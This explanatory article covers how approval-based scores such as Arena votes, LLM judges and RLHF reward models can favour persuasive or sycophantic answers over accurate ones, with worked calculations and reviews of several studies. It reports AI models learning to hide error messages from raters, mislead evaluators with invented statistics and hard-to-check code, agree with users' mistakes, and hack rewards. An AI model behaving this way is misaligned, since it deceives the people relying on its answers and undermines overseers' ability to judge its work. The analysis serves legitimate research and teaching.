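# Evaluation metrics that reward persuasiveness, and how leaderboards and sales shape what AI labs optimise

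## How are AI models scored by human approval?

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use scores to compare their models and train new ones. Some scores count correct answers. Others record whether a person liked a model's answer, and people sometimes like answers that are wrong. An approval score can therefore rise when a model becomes more convincing but no more accurate.

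Arena, a public website where people compare AI models' answers and vote for the better one, counts a vote for a wrong answer as much as a vote for a correct one when ranking models. In one case, a visitor saw two replies to a question about cake pans. One said that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, and the other correctly explained the difference in volume. The visitor voted for the first. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a baker who trusted the winning answer could end up with nearly twice as much batter as the pan holds. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that published the case, attributes the vote to the wrong answer's more confident look. That is a guess, since the voter gave no reasons, and Surge AI had a motive to pick an embarrassing example because it runs a competing leaderboard.

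### Answer keys and approval

Other tests score a model against an answer key. A developer gives the model problems with known solutions and reports the share of its final answers that match, so nobody's impression of an answer affects the score. The drawback is that most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a cover letter, a travel plan or advice about a quarrel, has no answer key.

An approval score is any score that comes from people's votes, ratings or clicks rather than from a check against a correct answer. People may choose the better of two answers to the same prompt (a pairwise vote), give a single answer a star rating, or press a thumbs-up button. Sometimes the company doesn't ask for a judgement and instead records whether the user comes back the next day. One leaderboard can mix several signals. For example, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings,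 shows that Arena's separate leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks of many steps) has a column that compares praise with complaints.

A large language model can also take the human rater's place and grade other models' answers, in which case it is called an LLM judge. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research group behind Arena used strong models as judges before it opened the public vote. Some LLM judges compare answers with a known solution, which tests correctness. If a judge instead picks whichever answer a human would probably prefer, its score is an indirect measure of human approval, and the judge may copy human weaknesses along with human taste.

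Many people do want AI models to be truthful. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked in a survey how an AI model should behave. About 49% asked for truthfulness, while most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the replies. The respondents disagreed about what truthfulness means. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Even people who want a true answer can only vote for the one that seems true to them.

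### Persuading and flattering

Persuasiveness and sycophancy can both raise people's approval of an answer without making it more accurate. Persuasiveness is how far an answer moves a person towards accepting what it says, whether or not it is true. It is not a fault in itself, since a good teacher needs it. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

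Researchers measure different behaviours as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several: agreeing with a false factual claim, endorsing what a user did in a personal conflict, supporting the user's political views, and leaving the framing of a question unchallenged. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tests for only two behaviours. The first, sycophantic agreement, occurs when the model's answer matches a user's false claim. For example, if the right answer is 6, a model that agrees with a user who says 5 is being sycophantic, while agreeing with a user who says 6 would be genuine agreement. The second, sycophantic praise, is exaggerated praise of the user ("You are fantastic"). It counts whether or not the user's claim is correct, so researchers need an answer key to detect sycophantic agreement but not this kind of praise.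 *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes praise of the user's work, and finds that most sycophantic praise is about the work.

In an extreme example of sycophancy, the "hard-sycophantic" chatbot in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) is instructed to agree with whatever the user believes, find reasons why the user may be right, and back down at any objection. Another set of instructions in the paper tells the model to sound reassuring and express as little doubt as possible. These instructions concern how sure the model sounds, so a model could follow them while telling the user something they had never believed.

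Persuasion and sycophancy can each occur without the other. A model that argues a user out of a correct belief is persuading by contradicting the user. If it calls a user's essay brilliant when the user already thought so, it flatters without changing any belief. The cake-pan answer may have won by persuasion, if the voter had no prior view about pans. Another pair of answers that Surge AI took from Arena's data looks more like sycophancy. The user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer called this "a thrilling challenge" and gave a five-year plan, while the losing answer pointed out that a ten-million-fold return is mathematically impossible.

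In practice, persuasion through argument and persuasion through agreeableness often mix. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) separates their effects on opinion and raises the possibility that a model could sound as if it agreed while advancing a position the user rejects. It is less clear how much flattery contributes. In the experiment behind *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the share of a chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning was a better predictor of whether participants' choices converged than explicit agreement was, and flattery was the worst predictor. This is a correlation from one experiment, but it suggests that compliments, the easiest part of sycophancy to notice, may not be the part that influences people.

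### A vote on Arena

Arena is the best-known source of pairwise votes. It began as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt of their choice, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it draws new models for the next prompt (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*). Votes that people cast when they already know the names do not affect the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*), which keeps brand loyalty out of the score.

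The procedure has no comparable check for errors. Arena's *How It Works* asks visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", which they can do without checking any facts. The vote also does not record why the person preferred an answer, or by how much. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on models that search the web, does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government, describes the rankings as measures of preference, not direct measures of factual accuracy.

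When three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons for themselves, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, and experts and users could share a mistaken preference, but the result shows that voters respond to something in the answers rather than choosing at random.

Users sometimes pick a winner even when two replies are nearly the same. Jung and colleagues examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025, of which 27.5% were ties of both kinds. More than 1,000 of the prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", to which two models give much the same reply, but users picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Jung and colleagues interpret these choices as arbitrary votes that add noise to the ranking. Users may instead have chosen by tone, since replies to a greeting differ in little else. Random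 votes pull all models' scores closer together without favouring any model, whereas a consistent preference for a certain tone would raise the scores of models that have it.

### From votes to points

A leaderboard has to turn millions of separate votes into one number per model. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for estimating the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, set it out. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

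P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is the constant 2.718. Equal strengths give one half. If a is larger than b by 0.08, the formula gives 1.083 / 2.083, or 52%. Only the difference between the two strengths matters, so adding the same amount to every model's strength changes nothing.

A computer estimates the models' strengths by finding the set of strengths that would make the votes people cast most probable. A model that wins 60% of its matches against strong opponents therefore ranks higher than one that wins 60% against weak opponents. Fleisig and colleagues note that the resulting ranking amounts to a Borda count, an old election rule that ranks candidates by the average probability that a voter prefers them to the others. Whether an answer is true affects the ranking only through its influence on the vote.

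The raw strengths are small decimals, so Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000. That puts them in the range of Elo ratings, the points that rank chess players, and the site calls the step "purely cosmetic". The factor of 400 goes with a version of the formula in powers of ten, as realcwl, a personal blog about the ranking method, sets out. (For strengths in powers of e, as above, the matching factor is about 174.) A win rate p then corresponds to a gap of

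400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points.

For a win rate of 52%, p / (1 − p) is 0.52 / 0.48, or 1.083. Its base-10 logarithm is 0.0348, and 400 times that is about 14 points.

This conversion shows how close the leading models are. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard using 9,241,799 votes. The scores below come from that leaderboard, and the margins of error and vote counts come from IT之家's report a week later. The word in brackets after each model's name is its effort setting.

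| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 52% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 54% |

The top two models' margins of error overlap, so it is unclear which is ahead. The tenth model should win 46 of every 100 decisive votes against the leader, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should win more than one in five. Large differences in ability also may not show up on this leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Arena's agent ranking by more than eight percentage points, but in everyday chat it scores one point less than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company.

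The scores are so close that a slight advantage in style could matter a good deal. A style that raised a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52% would add 14 points to its score, and 15 points separate third place from first. Evidence is needed to show whether voters do reward style in this way, and which styles they reward.

### The same judgement as a training target

Human preference also shapes models before they reach any leaderboard. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant and shapes how it answers questions. A common post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

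Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe three steps in RLHF. First, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Second, the developer uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an answer. Third, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model is needed because people could never rate so many answers themselves. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula also, where a and b now stand for the scores of two answers instead of two models.

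Reward models lose much of the detail in raters' judgments. Raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but the training merged their feedback into a single reward. If raters often mistake confident wrong answers for right ones, the reward model learns to score confidence highly, and it has no separate measure of honesty to correct this.

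The same human weakness can therefore affect both training and evaluation. Suppose that raters overlook certain errors when the prose is confident. Training on their ratings pushes the assistant towards confident prose. The developer then tests the assistant on a leaderboard whose voters overlook the same errors, and the higher score seems to confirm that the assistant has improved. An exam with an answer key could expose the problem, but only on questions with known answers.

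How often this happens depends on who the raters are and how carefully they work. A paid rater with instructions and time to look things up may catch what a casual visitor misses. Besides RLHF, developers train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that companies disclose little about the mix of methods they use.

The same votes can be used both to train models and to test them. Arena passes some of its users' feedback to model developers, sells them evaluations, and tests their unreleased models. When it was called LMArena, it told users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

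Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. Votes may track the quality of answers fairly well until laboratories start training models to win them, and less well after that.

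## Why can an approval score favour the more convincing answer over the more accurate one?

An approval score can rise because a model gets more answers right, or because people accept more of its wrong ones. To separate the two effects, suppose that a rater reads each answer and either approves of it or doesn't. The rater approves of every right answer and of some wrong ones. Call the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as right the false acceptance rate. Then

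approval = accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate.

Suppose a rater approves every correct answer and some wrong ones. Model A is right 80% of the time, and the rater approves 20% of its wrong answers, so its approval score is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 84%. Model B is right only 70% of the time, but the rater approves 60% of its wrong answers, so its score is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 88%. B scores four points higher than A even though it is ten points less accurate.

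An approval score falls only when the rater catches an error, so a model with more convincing errors can score higher despite making more of them. Suppose models A and B each give 100 answers. A makes 20 errors and the rater catches 16, so the rater approves 84 answers. B makes 30 errors and the rater catches 12, so the rater approves 88. B scores higher, but someone who relies on the approved answers would get a wrong one 20% of the time with B (18 of 88) and 5% of the time with A (4 of 84).

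The same thing happens in a pairwise vote. If the voter's approval of one answer is independent of their approval of the other, they approve of B alone in 0.88 × 0.16, or 14.1%, of comparisons and of A alone in 0.84 × 0.12, or 10.1%. The remaining 75.8% are ties. Splitting them evenly brings B's win rate to 52%, a lead of about 14 points on Arena's scale. If a leaderboard dropped the ties instead, B would win 58% of the remaining votes, a lead of about 58 points. Independence is a simplification, because real voters see both answers side by side. A right answer may expose the mistake in the other one, or a confident wrong answer may make the right one look doubtful.

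Improving accuracy can still raise an approval score more than becoming more persuasive does. An extra percentage point of accuracy adds (1 − false acceptance rate) points to the score, and an extra point of false acceptance adds (1 − accuracy). For model A those gains are 0.8 and 0.2, so accuracy adds four times as much. For model B they are 0.4 and 0.3. The gain from accuracy shrinks as the false acceptance rate rises, and it would be zero if every error were accepted.

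### If raters check answers, or reject right ones

The table shows how the comparison changes if the raters look up a random share of the answers and catch every error in the ones they check.

| Share of answers checked | A's approval | B's approval | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 88% | 52% |
| 29% | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| 50% | 82% | 79% | 48.5% |
| All | 80% | 70% | 45% |

Checking fewer than a third of the answers is enough to give the two models equal scores, but the checks have to be random. If people choose which answers to check, they will probably pick the ones that seem doubtful and miss B's errors, which seem plausible.

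Raters also reject some right answers. The formula then becomes

approval = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this version for LLM judges. Their example is a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. The scores it gives overstate accuracy for models that are right less than 75% of the time and understate it for models that are right more often. A model with 50% accuracy would score 60%, and one with 90% would score 84%.

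This judge shrinks the gap between the models but still ranks them correctly. As long as a judge makes errors at the same rates for every model and accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the more accurate model gets the higher score. The ranking can flip only if the error rates differ between models, as they do for A and B. Much of the dispute over approval scores is about whether these rates differ in practice, and whether training makes them differ more.

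A judge's approval scores can rank two models in the opposite order from their accuracy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but an LLM judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and a second judge scored it 11.5 points lower. Mistral Large accepted Qwen's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but for Gemma the difference was only 9 points. The judges were automated, and the result does not establish that Qwen's errors were more persuasive. It does show that a ranking can reverse when a judge's rates of accepting right and wrong answers differ between models.

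Raters can also lower an accurate model's score by rejecting its right answers. If they rejected 10% of both models' right answers, A would score 76% and B 81%, and B's lead would grow from four points to five. If they rejected 10% of A's right answers and none of B's, perhaps because A contradicts people more, the lead would be twelve points. The second case is plausible because users in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* were less satisfied with the chatbot persona that was best at keeping its right answers under pressure.

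### What a rater cannot see

The discussion so far has treated each model's false acceptance rate as fixed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why RLHF might raise it. Raters often see only part of what a model did. For instance, a person who gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up usually hasn't seen the web pages it read to write the answer. The rater has to guess the rest, and training then rewards whatever leads to a favourable guess.

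Their theory compares two values for each way an agent might behave. The true value is how good the results are for the person. The apparent value is how good the person would think them, on average, from what they can see. The person overestimates some results and underestimates others, so

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a better reference behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than the reference and the person overestimates it more. In overjustification, the person underestimates the agent less than they would the reference, but the agent's true value is lower because it sacrificed some of that value to look good. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the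 next step.

According to the theorem, if RLHF settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best, and would not have chosen the truly best behaviour, then the behaviour it settles on must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above. The chosen behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour, so the person must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

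The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that raters choose between two runs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to how good each run looks to them. It also assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and treats them as if the raters had seen everything. Finally, it assumes that the raters don't know the agent's general strategy. An ideal reasoner who did know it could work out how often the agent hides things and discount for that, which would make apparent and true value equal. Real people are less consistent than the formula assumes, but Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

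The main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install a second package called CUDA, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can add a short command that suppresses error messages. A hidden failure is one point worse for the user than a visible one.

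Suppose the second installation works half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the rater thinks the agent is as likely to have stopped there as to have hidden a failure.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value the rater assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installed | 11 | Two successes | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | One success, one error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | One success | −2 |
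| Agent stopped after the driver | 1 | One success | −2 |

An agent that leaves its errors visible is worth 3.5 points on average, the mean of 11 and −4, and the rater also values it at 3.5. An agent that hides them is worth 3.0, but the rater values it at 4.5, even though the rater suspects a hidden failure half the time. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors. With these payoffs, hiding scores higher until the rater suspects a hidden failure more than five times in six. In general, the threshold is 5 / (5 + r), where r is the number of extra points lost when a failure is hidden.

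More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose instead that the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. The agent should now stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater estimates its value at −4.4. Trying the installation with the errors visible is worth −2.5, and the rater estimates that correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt something that will probably fail, only because the attempt clears it of suspicion, which is called overjustification.

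In simulations, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicts. Lang and colleagues also tried a learning method that accounts for what the rater can see. It found the best behaviour in three of four test cases but failed on the first case above. There, a successful installation produces the same log with or without the suppressing command, so no amount of feedback could teach the method which version the user prefers.

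A chatbot's answer resembles the log in this example. The user sees the text but not how well the evidence supports it, so leaving out a doubt has the same effect as suppressing an error message. The example uses a simulated rater and invented payoffs, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which RLHF with time-limited raters produced this sort of deceptive behaviour.

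### Why approval might still track truth

The best answer is often also the most convincing. Correct reasoning is consistent when a reader follows it, while a wrong answer tends to conflict with something the reader knows or can look up. On this view, a model can usually win approval most quickly by being right.

Training theory gives some support to this. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with a grader that makes random mistakes. They found that training raises accuracy if the grader accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and lowers it if the grader accepts a smaller share. When accuracy is rising, the grader's mistakes slow the improvement but in theory don't change the accuracy the model eventually reaches. When they trained a small model on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted grades, accuracy began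 to fall at about the predicted point. Even model B's raters, who accept 60% of its errors, accept a much larger share of its right answers, so the theory predicts that training on their ratings would raise accuracy.

Suppose a developer trains model A to reproduce only its approved answers. Of the 84 answers in every 100 that raters approve, 80 are right, so the new version is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, even though the raters miss a fifth of the errors. But every remaining error is one that fooled a rater, so the false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 100%.

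A model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes only if they follow a pattern. If the grader reliably accepts wrong answers that have some recognisable feature, the model can learn to produce that feature. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated graders and found that the main distinction was whether the errors were random or exploitable. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while wrong acceptances that the model could learn to trigger sometimes stopped its progress or made it collapse, even when they were rare at first. If human raters reliably trust a confident tone, a model can learn to exploit their errors too.

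Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out whether training makes a model more or less likely to agree with a false belief in a user's prompt. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a model initially agrees with the user's mistake half the time and corrects it half the time, and β is 1, it will agree 73% of the time after training when agreement earns one unit more reward than correction, and 27% of the time when correction earns one unit more. Even when agreement earns the extra unit, a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time would agree less than 3% of the time after training, so a model that is sure of its facts has some protection.

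Whether weak training favours agreement or correction depends on which earns more reward on average. Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn less, because lopsided votes count for more than close ones. Suppose agreement wins nine comparisons out of ten with 55% of the votes, and correction wins the tenth with 95%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward still favours correction, so a few errors that nearly everyone spots can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement.

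Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The reward models favoured correcting the user on most prompts, but on about 30–40% they gave agreement a higher average score. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others.

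Another defence of approval scores, that a company will make its model report honestly because it wants to look reliable, may fail even if users can check answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses this case mathematically and finds that honest reporting is never the company's best policy when its model is less reliable on the user's topic than advertised. The users in this theory reason carefully and know the company's policy, but they can't tell whether the model is as good on their topic as the company claims.

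Cheng and Reshidi start from the fact that a reliable source has reason to depart further from what people already expect. Suppose a shop owner expects sales to stay flat, and the model finds evidence pointing to growth of 10%. If that evidence is weak, an honest forecast should allow for the owner's view and might be perhaps 5%. A model as reliable as the advertisements claim would have better evidence and might forecast 9%. The weaker model therefore looks more reliable if it exaggerates. With these numbers, Cheng and Reshidi's equations give a forecast of 6.7% if the owner never checks. If the owner checks every forecast, it drops to 5.3%, still above the honest 5%.

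The result changes if people check mainly the answers that surprise them. The model can then avoid scrutiny by staying close to what the user already believes. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company's best policy makes some answers sycophantic, even when agreement itself is not rewarded. The theory assumes that the company cares only about looking reliable. A company that also lost money when its customers acted on bad forecasts would have more reason to be honest.

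### When approval and truth part

Approval is most likely to diverge from accuracy on hard questions. If a model is right 95% of the time, perfectly convincing errors can add at most 5 percentage points to its approval, but if it is right 30% of the time, they can add up to 70. Rad and colleagues point out that training can't reinforce a right answer the model never produces. On questions beyond the model's ability, training can therefore raise approval only by making wrong answers more acceptable.

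Raters also need time to check answers, and enough checking can reverse a ranking, as it did for models A and B. Their own beliefs may matter too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe a mistake in the prompt. This would apply to Arena, where voters judge answers to their own prompts, but the conjecture has not yet been tested.

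Raters who later learned that an answer had failed could correct their votes and be more careful next time, but most votes are cast before any such feedback. Talking more with the same model is a poor substitute for it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly logical user with no bias towards their own view becomes overconfident if the AI picks examples to fit that view and the user takes them for a fair sample. Each new example makes the user more certain without adding information about the world.

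Finally, errors are harder for raters to notice when a model sounds equally sure of everything, because they don't get the warning they would if it hesitated when it was likely to be wrong.

The two sides make different predictions about what happens as developers train on approval. If approval tracks truth, accuracy should rise with it, and letting raters check more answers should not change the ranking of models much. If training is mainly making answers more persuasive, approval should rise on hard questions while accuracy stays flat or falls, and more checking should change the ranking. A higher false acceptance rate would not show which side is right, because the rate also rises when training removes only the obvious errors. In the calculation for model A, it rose from 20% to 100%, but the number of wrong answers that the rater accepted barely changed, from 4 in every 100 answers to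 about 5. An experiment therefore has to measure both accuracy and false acceptance on the same questions, before and after training.

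## Does training on approval make models better at convincing people of wrong answers?

The best-known experiment to measure both accuracy and false acceptance before and after RLHF is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that training left accuracy roughly unchanged while people accepted many more wrong answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code and found that the models had not seen most of the text they were answering questions about. After correcting one of the three experiments, Chandna and colleagues found that training raised accuracy by more than twenty points.

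### The experiment

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answers a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by picking one of two options and arguing for its choice. The wrong option is the one that had tempted the most human readers. In the second, the model writes a Python program for a difficult coding problem. The program counts as correct if it passes every test that comes with the problem (34 on average).

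None of the three rewards used in training measured correctness directly. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of earlier answers to such questions, and another on 38,716 comparisons from Arena. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

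Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, with three minutes per question and access to the passage, which would have taken well over ten minutes to read in full. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one.

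| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The error rate covers all answers, right and wrong. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. False acceptance rose by 24.1 points in that row and by 18.3 points for programs.

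In the earlier calculation for model A, training raised false acceptance only by removing the obvious errors. That can't explain these results, because accuracy barely changed and the false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Assuming accuracy stayed the same, the approval and error figures imply that evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs in every 100. For reading, they approved about 11 more wrong answers with the task-specific reward and 8 more with the Arena reward. With the task-specific reward, they also rejected about 5 more right answers, so training did not simply make all the model's answers more believable.

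Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third. The evaluators were no lazier with programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, or quoted lines irrelevant to its answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented statistics and selective quotations more convincing. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Some wrong programs from the trained model passed every test the evaluator tried, including one that passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled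 code, which made errors harder to find by reading.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself. Accuracy went up, and false acceptance rose much less than with the other rewards. Since the training was otherwise similar, this suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect.

### What the models had not seen

Chandna and colleagues had meant to build on this work. They re-ran the reading experiment with the Arena reward, and as in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. Before RLHF, the original model already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that was working out its answers from the passage would not be expected to do this.

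The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions, and it judged that the shortened one no longer settled the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Training therefore had little to improve except how good the argument sounded, because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it.

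The task-specific reward model had the same problem even earlier, because it had also been trained on human judgements without the passages. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which people find harder to check, but they did not test this. Cut-off text seems less likely to explain the whole effect here, because the model received most problems in full and the evaluators' error rate still rose by 14.4 points, nearly as much as in the worst reading result.

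They corrected and re-ran only the reading experiment with the Arena reward. Both the model and the reward model now received the full passage. This required replacing Llama 2, which can't take in such long texts, with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, where the original had it answer first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a change from about 52% to 50% in the original. (Their appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%, which is larger still.)

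To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from letting the model and reward model read the story. They also report that reward hacking, which they define here as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This is weaker evidence, because accuracy that starts near 50% on a two-option question has little room to fall, and a model that learned only to argue better would also stay near 50%. The result also conflicts with their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original reward hacking, because the hacking did not return when the text was removed again.

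When Chandna and colleagues raised these problems, Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that a reward model without the article imitates people who don't have time to check a long one. They also said that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford the alternative. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues didn't mention these choices in their paper. They also point out that the human judges in the earlier work it drew on had help, such as marks showing which quotations were genuine.

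The reply is a reasonable defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, but a weaker defence of hiding it from the model being trained. A hurried rater may not read an article, but a developer who wants good answers about it would normally give it to the model. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about well-run RLHF, though it may still show what happens when a model is trained on questions that neither it nor its raters can settle.

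The criticism is hard to reconcile with one of the original results, that accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself. If they used the same shortened passages in that run, the passages or the wording of the answer options must have contained some useful information.

### Would the remaining errors be more convincing?

Chandna and colleagues' corrected model was right far more often, but they did not repeat the human evaluation, so they did not measure whether people would have caught its remaining errors. The original finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers still stands for the models whose answers they saw.

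If training raises accuracy enough, people could accept fewer wrong answers overall even though each remaining error is much harder to catch. For a rough calculation, suppose false acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment with the Arena reward, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run. Before training, people would accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions (46.7% of 51 errors). After training, they would accept about 20 (70.2% of 28 errors). With the original accuracies of 52% before training and 50% after, the number of accepted errors would instead rise from about 22 to 35.

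These figures mix different models, so they only illustrate the possibilities. But they show that a more accurate model's errors can also be more persuasive, and that this doesn't necessarily leave people worse informed.

### Agreement, evasive language and training stages

Other studies measure different effects of preference training, of which sycophancy is the best established. As *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people comparing answers tended to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising a model to satisfy those preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

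Shapira and colleagues found that reward models sometimes score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. This happened on slightly more prompts when the user challenged a model's first answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user merely suggested a wrong answer. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The theory also predicts that stronger training can reverse the effect. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Agreement usually earns 0, but one agreeing answer in a hundred is charming enough to earn 5. On average, correction earns far more. With training strength β = 1, the formula given earlier lowers agreement slightly, to 48%. With β = 2, it raises agreement to 97%, because the model has learned to produce the charming answer. A developer who checked only the average reward, or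 stopped after light training, would miss the reversal.

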